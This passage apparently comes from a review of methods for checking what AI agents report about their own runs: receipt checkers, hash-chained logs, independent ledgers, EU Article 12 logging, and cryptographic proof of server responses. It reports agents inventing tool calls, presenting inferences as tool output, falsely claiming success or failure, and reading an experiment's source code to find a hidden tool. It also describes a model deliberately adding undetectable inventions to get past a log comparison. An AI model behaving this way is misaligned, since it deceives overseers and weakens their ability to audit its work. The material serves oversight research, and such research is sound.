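These figures probably overstate how well NabaOS works. Basu simulated each invented tool call by inserting an identifier that matched no receipt, which is what the software looks for. Real agents make vaguer claims, such as having "looked through the inbox", and the software first has to recognise that these refer to tool calls. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than the inserted ones.

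The overall detection rate of 91% also doesn't match the rates for the six types of error. Each type appears in 200 scenarios, so the overall rate should be the plain average of the six, which is about 87%. Basu does not explain the difference. It is also unclear why NabaOS missed 5.8% of the invented calls if looking up an identifier is deterministic, as Basu writes.

### Why it is harder to catch an inference stated as fact

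NabaOS checks a count by comparing two numbers, but no field in a receipt records whether Alice is worried. If the model writes that she is, NabaOS has to distinguish a report of what the email contained from a conclusion drawn from it, and it relies mainly on the label the model attached. If the model labels a conclusion as direct tool output, NabaOS falls back on a rough comparison with the extracted facts, which is less reliable.

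Models do not always supply the labels. Claude supplied them in about 92% of cases, GPT-4 in 88% and open-weight models in 85%. NabaOS treats a response without labels as entirely ungrounded, which is cautious but not very informative.

The labels can also be wrong even when the model isn't trying to deceive. The open models tested by Ranjan and colleagues attributed 62% of their own words to the user when asked later. NabaOS has the model write the label immediately, while the tool output is still in the context, which should help. A deceptive model could label everything as tool output. The software would still catch invented calls and wrong counts, which it can check without labels, but it would lose most of its protection against inferences labeled as tool output.

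Wrong citations are difficult to catch because the software has to load the cited page again, and the website may refuse the request or have changed the page in the meantime.

### How often a flag is correct

If 5% of an agent's responses are faulty, only about 54% of NabaOS's flags are correct, even with a detection rate of 91%. Out of 10,000 responses, 500 are faulty and NabaOS flags 455 of them. It also flags 4% of the 9,500 good ones, which is 380, so 455 of its 835 flags are correct. With the lower detection rate of 87%, the share would be 53%, so the discrepancy in the benchmark affects it much less than the false alarms do.

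Maxwell's results show how much false alarms can increase outside a fixed benchmark. Epistemic Guard looks for claims of completed actions, such as "I deleted the file", and compares them with its receipts. On 250 stored test cases, it was right 93.2% of the time and raised false alarms on 10.2% of the good responses. On 60 new runs with real tool calls, some deliberately made to fail, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 good responses (38.2%). Six of these false alarms came from tool names that the software did not recognize. The other seven were honest reports of failure, like "I attempted this, but it failed", which the software misclassified as claims of success.

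The share of faulty responses also varies widely. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) gave 230 real financial questions to 18 combinations of model and harness. It counted a claim as hallucinated if nothing in the run record supported it and outside evidence contradicted it. The share of responses with at least one such claim ranged from 0.9% for GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness to 47.0% for the worst combination. The table below applies both checkers' error rates to these two shares and to the earlier 5%. The checkers look for somewhat different errors, so the results are only a rough guide.

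| Faulty responses | Correct flags, Basu's benchmark | Faulty among unflagged, Basu's benchmark | Correct flags, Maxwell's new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 17% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 5% | 54% | 0.5% | 12% |
| 47% | 95% | 7.7% | 69% |

Most flags are false alarms when the agent is careful, so a flagged response should be checked again before it is judged wrong. If the agent is careless, almost all flags are correct on Basu's figures, but about one in thirteen unflagged responses is still wrong.

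Zhou and colleagues found that many claims without support in the run record were true, so a flag doesn't show that a claim is false. If a checker had treated them all as hallucinations, between 43% and 91% of its flags would have been false alarms, depending on the model and harness. Models know a lot from training, and some barely used their tools. Claude Opus 5.5 made no recorded tool call in 56.5% of its responses when it ran in Codex.

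Zhou and colleagues check each claim against the run record and then, where that isn't enough, against outside sources. The agent's own reasoning in the record does not count as support, but a calculation does if the record contains the numbers it uses. In 93.1% of cases, two financial experts agreed on whether the record supported a claim, and the automatic check matched the experts' final verdict in 92.3%. Since the experts sometimes disagreed, some of a checker's apparent errors may reflect real ambiguity about what counts as support.

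### Linking each sentence to a passage

Receipts in NabaOS belong to tool calls, and the software has to work out which part of an output a sentence relies on. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, instead train a model to provide this link as it writes. For every sentence, the model names a tool call, copies the passage it relies on and states how the two are related. There are three relations, which the paper illustrates with a photo of a motorcycle:

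- **Quotation:** a text-recognition tool returns "Yamaha", and the sentence reports that the visible text reads "Yamaha".
- **Compression:** a tool returns a long description of the photo, and the sentence summarises it as a Yamaha motorcycle.
- **Inference:** one tool identifies the manufacturer and a web search returns the date of its first race, and the sentence combines them to answer when the manufacturer entered racing.

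A checker then verifies that the tool call exists, that the passage comes from its output and that the stated relation holds. A simple program could do the first two checks, but the third requires judgment, which another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, provided in the evaluation. NabaOS leaves out this third check. For the agent that logged itself out, NabaOS would confirm that the "Login" link existed. Under TRACER's scheme, the judge would also have to decide whether that link supports the conclusion that the login worked. A competent judge should say no, but judges can make mistakes.

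During training, the model was rewarded only if its answer was correct and every link passed. On 2,550 test questions about images, this training raised the share of answers whose links all passed from 77.5% to 93.6%, and the share of correct answers from 73.6% to 78.2%. But as Yu and colleagues point out, a valid link shows that the passage supports the sentence, not that the model used it. To get better evidence of use when building their training data, they removed a cited passage and discarded the example if neither the answer nor its links changed.

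The number of unsupported claims a checker accepts depends heavily on how strictly it judges support. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a receipt is intact from whether the evidence supports the claim. They damaged each of 16 valid receipts in nine ways, for example by altering a quotation or the order of events, and their software rejected all 144 damaged receipts. They then paired the intact receipts with misleading claims that shared many words with the evidence. A simple test that accepts a claim if at least half of its words occur in the passage accepted all 16. On a separate set of 384 claim-passage pairs, the word test accepted 32.3% of the unsupported claims, and a stricter test that also looked for conflicts between claim and passage accepted 7.3%.

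Arithmetic inferences are easier to check because software can repeat the calculation. Law and colleagues' chatbot links a figure, such as the 31.30% of abandoned purchases, to the two percentages and the subtraction that produced it. A reader can point at the figure to see which visitors it covers and how the chatbot calculated it.

In an experiment on whether showing linked steps helps people notice mistakes, ninety participants rated ten statements about shopping data, four of them wrong, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Participants who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones 1.63 on average, so they mostly believed them. The average was 0.03 among those who also saw program code and −2.17 among those who saw the linked steps. However, the version with linked steps also marked the errors in red, so the experiment does not show how many errors people would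 have found from the steps alone.

### What these checks miss

Receipts don't protect against a tool that returns wrong data. NabaOS would have signed a receipt for the count in Dip and colleagues' test that was 691 times too large, and it would have marked an agent's accurate repetition of that count as verified. Basu and Maxwell both state this limit, and Zhou and colleagues also count a tool error that an agent repeats as grounded.

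A misleading paraphrase can also pass. Suppose the landlord wrote that the rent would go up to 950 euros unless the tenant signed a new contract by Friday, and the agent reports that the rent is going up to 950 euros. The sender and the amount match the receipt, but the agent left out the condition. Dey and Collomosse have a separate label for evidence that supports a claim only when read out of context, but they say their method does not solve such cases, so the only remedy may be to read the whole email.

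Checking only the premises misses bad reasoning from true premises, as in the login case. A judge model can examine the reasoning, but the result depends on the judge's competence in the subject.

Checking the report claim by claim will not reveal what the agent left out. *ToolHACE* (2026), a collection of faulty answers based on tool output, treats omitted results as a separate type of error. Receipts help somewhat, because every call has one and the software can list those that the report never cites. In the login case, that list would include the receipt for the click on "Logout".

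## Whether the run record can itself be checked

The checks described so far compare an agent's report with its run record, so they are only as reliable as that record. When someone doubts an agent's account, the main evidence comes from the agent's side, because the harness usually writes both the record and any receipts.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether someone who was not present at a run can check its record. The paper uses the legal term "hearsay" for a record that rests only on the word of whoever wrote it. It examines three possible safeguards: a seal the harness puts on its own record, a careful reader, and a second writer, meaning a process outside the harness that keeps its own account of the same run.

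Five programming harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) each attempted fourteen repair tasks twice, with at most seven minutes per attempt. Eight tasks recreated faults from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software bugs. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, this gave 140 runs, which the paper calls the primary runs. The researchers then repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and did another 84 with GPT-5.5, using three of the harnesses. A sandbox around the harness kept a separate ledger, so the researchers could see where a run's record differed from what had happened.

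### What a hash chain proves

A hash chain extends the hashes used in receipts to a whole log. Suppose the log of the tenant's agent has three entries: the mailbox search, the landlord's email and the agent's closing message.

1. The software starts with a fixed, publicly known value, h₀.
2. It joins h₀ to the first entry, hashes the result and stores this hash, h₁, with the entry.
3. It joins h₁ to the second entry and hashes them to get h₂, then does the same with h₂ and the third entry to get h₃.
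4. To check the log later, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the results with the stored hashes.

In general, hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ eₖ), where H is the hash function, eₖ is the entry and ‖ means "joined to". If someone later changes the rent in the stored email from 950 to 900 euros, h₂ no longer matches, and neither does h₃, which depends on h₂. A person who received h₃ on the day of the run can therefore check the entire log against one short value. That person has to be independent of the log's owner, so careful operators give the latest hash to an outsider or have a public service timestamp it.

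*VCT* (2026), which describes a system for verifiable chat transcripts, traces the method to the computer scientists Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. They combined the chain with keys that change over time, so that an intruder who takes over a computer cannot alter earlier entries without detection. *VCT* also notes that a simple chain fits chat conversations poorly, because users may legitimately edit an old prompt or regenerate an answer.

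*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) warns that although Amazon's cloud logging service protects its logs with digests, users still have to trust Amazon as the operator. That trust is reasonable unless the operator is a party to the dispute.

A chain also can't ensure that an entry was true when it was written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider's own record and then made aider write false entries in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a claim the model had never made, that every test passed. The chain verified on all 28 records, as it should have, because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them.

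Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves the point about omissions more generally. In two hypothetical versions of the same month, an agent's log lists the same two emails, each with the required approval. The agent sent only those two emails in the first version, but in the second it also sent a third without approval, which the log omits. The logs, hashes and signatures are identical, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both versions. Since the claim "A person approved every email" is true only in the first, the only safe verdict in both is that the log can't settle it.

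Auditors distinguish a log's integrity (nobody has changed the entries) from its completeness (every event has an entry). Numbering the entries helps a little with completeness. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium website by the maker of a receipt tool, recommends numbering because a log with entries 0 and 2 is visibly missing entry 1. But numbering can't reveal an action that never received a number, because the sequence has no gap.

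### What current harnesses keep

Dai and colleagues had a model search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, OpenHands and Google's gemini-cli, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The model had to cite a file and line for every verdict, and it found no such record. The closest thing was an audit log that the software only adds to, which just three frameworks had. One of those three computes a checksum over its log.

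A model from another company repeated the search and gave the same verdict in fifteen of the sixteen cases and partial credit in the other. The researchers' human raters did not judge this question, so the result depends on two models' reading of the code, though the zero would be wrong only if both had missed the same feature. Claude Code was not in the sample because its source isn't public. Wang and colleagues also found little reporting of tamper-evident records in their review of 71 works on agent traces and related foundations.

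A run record can be incomplete even if no one has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. In one run, the model sent three at once. The harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, which it then sent. The saved record contains that last call and its result, but not the earlier reply or its rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent's records omit 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9.0%), with omissions in 19 of the runs. Most of the missing calls were sent together in one reply, and most of the others had an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept.

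This limits what an investigator can infer from a missing call. SWE-agent did not run the calls it refused, so a command missing from its record may indeed never have run. But the missing call doesn't show that the model never tried to run the command, which matters if the dispute is about what the agent attempted.

Among 365 unaltered records from all five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. All 33 looked orderly and complete, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had the ledger.

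### What readers can tell from a record

Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro read the records, and human volunteers repeated several of the tests on samples. With each record, the readers received two items the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code at the end. They had to list the agent's steps, name the fault it was working on, say whether it had fixed the fault, and judge whether anyone had altered the record. The models also had to quote the passages they relied on. A program located each quotation and labelled it by author: the agent, the harness recording a tool's output, or someone outside the harness. Five human raters checked a sample of 100 labels and agreed with 82.

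The readers usually found the fault. Claude named it in 91% of the primary runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. When the models saw only the final code, none named it in more than 17%. Five volunteers each read one record per task, and their majority vote named the fault in 11 of 14 cases. Part of this success did not depend on the harness's record. Claude still named the fault in 64% of runs when it saw only the failing test and the final changes, and in 86% when the researchers replaced the harness's record with what the sandbox had captured from outside.

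The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. They also had to say which of their quotations were corroborated, meaning based on something other than the agent's own words. Claude classed 87% of its quotations as corroborated, but the program classed 69% that way, so Claude overstated the share by 18 points. DeepSeek overstated its share by 46 points and Gemini by 55. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted that Claude would overstate its share on those runs by at least 10 points, and it did so by 30.

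Even the program's standard was lenient, because it counted tool output that the harness itself had filed. Only 16 to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness. This is weak evidence about the readers, since the two extra items were the only such material they had. More worryingly, 4 to 15% of the quoted passages did not appear in the material at all. When an investigator has a model read a log, it is worth having an ordinary program look up each quotation and report who wrote that part of the log.

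To study tampering, the researchers took 115 records and changed a copy of each by removing, rewriting or adding one entry. They made the changes carefully enough that a model shown the original and the copy side by side picked the altered one 57.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Cruder changes might be easier to spot. Each reader then judged the originals and copies separately.

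The last two columns of this table show what a verdict would be worth if one record in ten had been altered.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged | Flags that are correct | Altered among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 51% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 21% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 18% | 3% |
| Three people, by majority | 37% | 10% | 30% | 7% |

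Claude is the best of the four at telling altered records from clean ones. If 100 of 1,000 records are altered, Claude flags about 49 of those and about 47 of the 900 clean ones, so 49 of its 96 flags, or 51%, are correct. Of the 904 records it doesn't flag, 51 are altered, or about 6%. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate but weak grounds for an accusation, and the absence of a flag only lowers the probability of tampering from 10% to 6%. Gemini flags more of the altered records, but it also flags so many clean ones that its flags are much less reliable.

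Readers had particular trouble with omissions. Claude flagged 66% of the copies with an added entry but only 39% of those with an entry removed. The researchers also showed Claude and DeepSeek the false records that aider had written, along with honest ones, and asked whether each was a faithful account. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek did worse than guessing, because it called 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful but also 11 of 14 honest ones.

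Both did better with the added statement about the tests, which Claude flagged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. But when the researchers only asked what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the statement as the agent's own report every time. Readers seem much more likely to notice a suspicious passage when someone has asked about it.

### Comparing two accounts

A harness has to exchange messages with a model and act on files and programs. Dai and colleagues put their second writer at these two points. All traffic between the harness and the model passes through a program that logs each request and reply. The sandbox logs every file that changes and every process that starts, along with the process's exit code, a number that shows whether it finished successfully. Both logs go into a ledger that the harness can't edit. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps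 its latest entry. Another small program copies the harness's record as the harness writes it, which exposes any later edit.

Software then compares the ledger with the record in both directions, so nobody has to judge whether an entry looks plausible. It finds omissions, such as SWE-agent's refused replies, which are in the ledger but missing from the record. It also finds inventions and rewrites, such as the statement about passing tests that aider added, which appear only in the record. Every record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code for dividing the file into comparable pieces. Some formats also need exemptions for text that a harness may legitimately add.

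Outside a sandbox, a second record of an agent's actions can come from a system the organisation already runs. Zhao constructs an example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments sent in a month and passes every check, while the company's mail gateway, which handles all external email, recorded four. The gateway's record proves that a fourth email went out. But a person might also use the agent's account, so establishing who sent the email takes further evidence, such as a record of which program connected to the gateway.

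### How well the comparison worked

In the easiest test, the comparison found every omission and invention in the 28 false records that aider had written. It found 98 of the 115 altered copies from the primary runs, with the clean originals available. These results overstate how well the method works in practice, because an auditor normally has a single record and no original to compare it with.

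Dai and colleagues therefore tried it on 115 altered records from the DeepSeek runs, one record at a time. The comparison found 109 of the alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 inventions. With the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the software also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals. They then added exemptions for harmless differences, which cut the false alarms to one, but they had already seen these records, so the false alarms are harder to assess.

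The GPT-5.5 runs removed this doubt because the researchers fixed all the rules before the first run. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on the 84 clean records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of those 84, but SWE-agent really had omitted them. The software also flagged all 199 clean records that the researchers compared with ledgers from different tasks, which shows that the rules were not too loose to catch anything.

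They later ran the other two harnesses with GPT-5.5 under the same rules, which brought the totals to 116 of 122 alterations found and no false alarms on 140 clean records. For one part of that count, they had to correct the scoring script, which could not read opencode's database exports properly and at first found only three of eight omissions there.

There were no false alarms in 140 records, but by a common rule of thumb the true false alarm rate could be as high as 3/140, or about 2%, if we treat the records as independent. Suppose again that one record in ten is altered. Even with a 2% false alarm rate, about 83% of flags would be correct, and fewer than 1% of unflagged records would be altered. With Claude as the reader, the corresponding figures were 51% and 6%.

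The researchers also tested whether a model could deliberately evade the comparison. They gave it the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add inventions that the software would not detect to each of 100 records. The original rules caught 65 of the 100 altered records. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers made a one-line repair. The repaired version caught all 50 in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from cline that the original rules had passed. The result is encouraging, but 50 attempts by one model are a modest test, and an organisation that relied on such a system would have to keep testing it.

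Giving the ledger to a reader helped far less. The models named the fault about as often as before on the primary runs, and Claude did so six points less often on the GPT-5.5 runs. Most of what they quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words. The ledger can prove that the agent said those words, but not that they are true. The researchers did not ask readers to look for alterations with the ledger in hand, so we don't know whether that would have gone better.

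The second writer adds little overhead. The program that logs model traffic delayed each call by about a millisecond. The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, although the researchers' version stored 2.78 times as much because it kept every intermediate copy.

### Who checks the second writer

The ledger protects against the harness, but the sandbox operator could in principle change the ledger. Some providers store the model calls they receive, so there may be another copy of that traffic. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Each copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the comparison gave the same results with either version.

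Such copies are not always available. For runs of Cline and opencode, which stream the model's output, the provider returned only 72% and 74% of the calls respectively, though all of those matched. The researchers fetched the copies for the first 84 runs within 24 hours, but a dispute may begin months later. Anyone who expects to need this evidence should ask early what the provider stores and for how long. Without a copy that the operator doesn't control, the ledger is still useful for checking the harness, but it can't settle a dispute in which the operator is under suspicion.

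A provider's copy covers only the traffic between harness and model, and that traffic can contain false information. In another experiment, a modified harness gave the model a false "passed" result whenever the task's test failed. The false result appeared in both the record and the model side of the ledger, so the two agreed, and a provider's copy would have contained it too. The exit codes on the other side of the ledger revealed the false result in all 11 runs in which it occurred and raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

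Like a receipt, the ledger can't show whether a tool returned correct data. All of these experiments involved short programming tasks in a sandbox run by a single team. Agents that work for days, or through a browser on other companies' websites, would need a second writer in different places, and nobody has measured how well that works.

### Earlier systems for logs that nobody trusts

In *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), a system for networks of computers whose owners don't trust one another, each computer keeps its own log. When computer A sends a message to computer B, A first logs the message and attaches a signed hash that covers its log up to that entry. B checks the signature, logs the message and replies with a signed hash of its own log. Each now holds proof that the other recorded the exchange. If A later presents a log without the message, its hashes won't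 match the one it signed, and B can show this to anyone. B can't add a message that A never sent, because the entry would need A's signature.

Other computers, acting as witnesses, collect the signed hashes and check that each computer keeps a single log instead of showing different versions to different partners. They also feed the logged inputs into a reference copy of the software and check whether it produces the logged outputs. This replay requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, so it doesn't transfer easily to language models, whose answers usually vary between runs. Dai and colleagues compare two accounts of the same run instead of replaying it.

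Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledged that their system could not detect some false reports. For example, a faulty weather station might report a light breeze as a heavy gale, and its log would still be in perfect order. Catching the error takes outside information, such as readings from nearby stations or a satellite image.

Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), consider a log written by a single untrusted author, a situation much like that of an agent's harness. They stress that if the author knows nobody will audit an entry, the author can change it undetected, however good the cryptography. In their system, the people who submit entries pass the log's signed hashes on to auditors, who demand proof that each new version still contains everything in the old one. They arranged the hashes in a tree to make frequent audits practical. For a log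 of 80 million events, this reduced the proof that a given event is in the log from as much as 800 megabytes with a simple chain to 3 kilobytes.

*NovaFabric* (2026) applies similar methods to agents. Independent witnesses jointly sign each checkpoint of the log before a client accepts it, which prevents the operator from showing one version to an auditor and another to a customer. This protects the log more strongly than any method Dai and colleagues found in their sixteen frameworks. But Zhao's argument implies that witnesses who sign only what the operator submits can't vouch for events the operator left out.

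### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer through an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

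Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. An agent that screens job applicants would probably qualify, while one that searches a tenant's mailbox probably would not.

As Zhao points out, Article 12 requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could therefore presumably comply with a log written by its own harness, the kind of record Dai and colleagues call hearsay. The Futurium post argues that the law in effect requires records a stranger can verify, even where the text doesn't say so. This is an interpretation by someone with a tool to promote, but the practical concern is sound, because people will consult these logs mainly when they already doubt the operator.

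Technical standards may fill part of the gap. By September 2026, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. A draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven specified fields. As Zhao notes, these include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that the tenant's agent asked to send an email, but not to whom.

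Zhao proposes that guidance ask every organisation to name a second writer for each type of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. For email, the second writer could be the mail gateway. A second log of people's correspondence creates its own privacy risk, so it should contain only the fields needed for the comparison, and the organisation should limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

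## Proving what an outside service sent back

A second writer can record what response an agent received, but people outside the organisation may not trust that record either. Suppose the tenant's agent reports that the bank's website confirmed a rent payment of 900 euros, while the landlord's agent insists that the tenant never paid. The tenant's agent offers a captured response, a saved copy of what the bank's server sent. A mediator deciding between them needs to know who could have written that copy.

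### From pasted text to the server's log

This table ranks six kinds of evidence, starting with the weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Who has reason to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Text pasted into a report | The agent produced this text | People who already trust the agent |
| Screenshot | Somebody produced this image | People who trust whoever supplied it |
| Capture from a proxy, a program that relays the agent's web traffic | This data passed through the proxy | People who trust the proxy's operator |
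| Notarised session | The server sent this data while a witness took part in the connection | People who trust the witness |
| Response signed with the server's private key | The holder of the key signed this data | Anyone with the matching public key |
| The server's own log | What the server's operator recorded, including responses the agent has not shown | People who trust the server's operator |

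A screenshot is hardly better evidence than pasted text, because anyone can edit a web page in the browser before taking the picture. A proxy capture is useful only if someone other than the party offering it runs the proxy.

Whether the server's log is the best evidence depends on who is in dispute. The bank has no stake in a dispute between tenant and landlord, so its log is the best evidence there. The same applies to a model provider's copies of an agent's calls. But if the tenant is in dispute with the bank, the log comes from the tenant's opponent. A response that the bank signed at the time is then better evidence, because the bank can't change it afterwards.

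### Why a captured web session proves so little

Browsers and agents mostly connect to websites through TLS, the protocol behind the "s" in "https". A connection begins with a handshake, in which the server proves its identity and the two sides agree on secret keys. After that, the sender of each message adds a message authentication code, a short value calculated from the message and a shared key. The recipient repeats the calculation, and if the codes match, the message came unaltered from someone who holds the key.

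This is enough for the tenant's agent. It didn't write the message itself, so the bank must have. The mediator can't reason this way, because the agent's side holds the same key as the bank. It could change "paid: 0" to "paid: 900", calculate a new code and present a session that looks valid, as TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. (TLSNotary is a project that develops software for proving what a website sent.) The server's public-key signature during the handshake covers only the setup of the connection, not the messages that follow.

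Someone willing and able to forge a session can produce a matching code for false data as easily as for genuine data. The code therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence about whether the data is genuine. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) concludes that a session someone ran alone is exactly as convincing as a screenshot.

That is right about deliberate forgery, but agents often misreport things without planning to deceive. A model that invents a bank's answer in its closing message usually hasn't also altered the harness's files. A capture written by the harness is therefore fairly good evidence that the model didn't make the answer up, though it is poor evidence if the person who runs the harness has a reason to cheat.

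### Signatures with shared and public keys

Some services sign their responses. *RFC 9421*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for this, uses the word "signature" for two different things, so an investigator who hears that a response is signed should ask which kind of signature it has.

One kind of signature uses a secret key that both sides hold, usually with a method called HMAC. As with TLS codes and NabaOS receipts, anyone who can check such a signature can also create one. An older IETF draft, *draft-cavage-http-signatures*, notes that shared secrets rule out non-repudiation, meaning proof that the sender can't later deny. If the bank and the tenant's agent share a key, the bank can claim that the agent wrote the response, and the mediator can't tell whether it did.

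The other kind uses a pair of keys. The bank signs with a private key that it keeps secret and publishes a second key that can only check signatures. The mediator can then check the response without asking the bank, even if the bank now regrets what it sent. Unless somebody stole the private key, only the bank could have signed the response.

A signature that covers only the response can mislead if nobody knows what the request was. A signed "confirmed" might refer to the rent for March or for April. RFC 9421 therefore lets a server include parts of the request in what it signs.

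The main drawback of signatures is that the service has to cooperate. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019) point out in *DECO* that adding signatures is costly for websites and gives them control over what their users can prove. A company that expects complaints about its prices may prefer not to sign the prices it sends.

### A code that only the server could issue

Shared-key methods work well when the agent doesn't hold the key. The blog post *How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?* describes an experiment in which 78 agents had to find and use a tool on a company's website. The tool tidies the layout of JSON, a common data format. The agents had to return the server's raw response and list every request they made. The author varied how easy the tool was to find from round to round.

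An agent could have tidied the data itself and claimed that the website had done it, so the text of the response didn't prove who had. The server added the time and an HMAC code to every successful response. It calculated the code from the data, the time and a secret key that no agent could access. Anyone could submit the data, time and code to a public web address to check whether the code matched.

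The author ran three checks on each claimed success:

1. The code had to be valid.
2. The time had to fall within that round, so that an agent couldn't reuse a code from an earlier one.
3. No other agent could have submitted the same code, so that several agents couldn't share one success.

The author verified 53 successes, and no invented success passed the check. But the codes caught less fabrication than the author had expected. "Most agents that failed said so," the author writes. The false statements were mostly in the details. One model reported a success with a log of exactly one request, although the task took at least two, one to find the tool and one to use it. The code proved that the success was real and only the log was wrong. The same model had also garbled its copies of the server's responses, but the author could still use the code to confirm the success. In the last round,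 two agents checked their own codes before reporting, without being asked.

The codes could not catch false reports of failure, because an agent that finds nothing receives no code to check. When the tool was at an unusual address, five of eight agents reported that the website had no such tool.

The paper doesn't report how many agents claimed success without a valid code, so we can't tell from the experiment how often such codes stop a false claim. The code also includes the data and the time but not who requested the data. If two agents submit the same code, at least one of them copied it, and the code doesn't show which.

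The secret also has to be kept out of the agents' reach. In an early version of the experiment, one agent was supposed to test the public website but instead read the experiment's source code on the local machine and found the tool's new address there. The author then ran every agent from an empty folder.

An outsider would also have to trust the company, which holds the key and runs the checking address. The company could issue a code for a request nobody made or declare a genuine code invalid. This didn't matter in the experiment because the person who wanted to know also ran the website. For a dispute with the company, the server should sign with a private key instead, which would take little extra work.

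### Adding a witness to the session

If a website signs nothing, a witness can take part in the connection while it happens. DECO and TLSNotary both do this without any change to the website, and they rely on the same idea: the client must not hold the complete key until it has handed over the data. In DECO, with the tenant's agent as the client, it works like this:

1. **The handshake.** The client picks a secret number a, and the witness picks a secret number b. They use a public point G on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which it is easy to calculate a·G from a but practically impossible to work backwards. The witness sends b·G to the client, which adds a·G and sends the sum to the bank. The bank has its own secret number s and calculates Z = s·(a + b)·G. The client can calculate only a·s·G and the witness only b·s·G. These two shares add up to Z, but neither side knows the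 other's.
2. **The split key.** The client and the witness turn their shares of Z into shares of the key for the authentication codes. They use two-party computation, a technique for calculating a result from two secrets without revealing either. If the bank's key were 42, the client might hold 25 and the witness 17.
3. **The request.** Together they calculate the authentication code for the client's request, and the client sends it to the bank. The witness does not learn the client's password. To the bank, this is an ordinary connection.
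4. **The commitment.** The client receives the encrypted response and passes it to the witness. From now on it can't swap the response for another.
5. **The missing share.** Only now does the witness reveal its 17. The client could forge messages with the complete key, but the witness already has the response.
6. **The disclosure.** The client reveals the line about the rent and hides the rest, such as the account balance. A zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone verify a statement about hidden data without seeing the data, shows that the revealed line really comes from the response.

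The proof depends on the order of steps 4 and 5. If the witness revealed its share before the client handed over the response, the client could forge it, just as in an ordinary session.

Revealing only part of a response creates a new way to cheat. Zhang and colleagues describe a bank customer who wants to appear richer. He sends customer service a message containing the text `"balance": $5000`. He then opens his list of messages in the same session and reveals only that text. The bank's server did send it, but as a copy of his own message. The client therefore also has to prove where in the response the text appeared.

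### What a witness costs

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) report that, with the split key, a small exchange (a 1-kilobyte request and a 2-kilobyte response) took 3.6 seconds on fibre, 10.4 on mobile 5G and 14.5 on cable. The client has to upload about 30 megabytes before the handshake begins, which takes about 52 seconds on a slow line of 5 megabits per second.

A faster method took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds on the same three connections. The witness relays the encrypted traffic between client and server, and the client later proves that the revealed text matches that traffic. But the client holds the complete key during the session, so it can insert a forged response if it can interfere with the network between witness and server. Some websites also block connections from data centres, where a witness is likely to run.

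TLSNotary supports only TLS 1.2, an older version that most servers still accept. PSE, the Ethereum Foundation lab that develops it, has paused work on TLS 1.3 support.

Notarisation adds more time to an agent's calls as the conversation gets longer, because each call contains the whole conversation so far and there is more data to notarise. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, used TLSNotary to prove what a model provider had sent to an agent. A first call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 2.46 seconds with a notary and 1.80 without. By the 32nd exchange, a notarised call took 6.61 seconds. Across five models, notarisation added 16 to 77% to the first call, but the 32nd took about two to eight times as long as a direct call.

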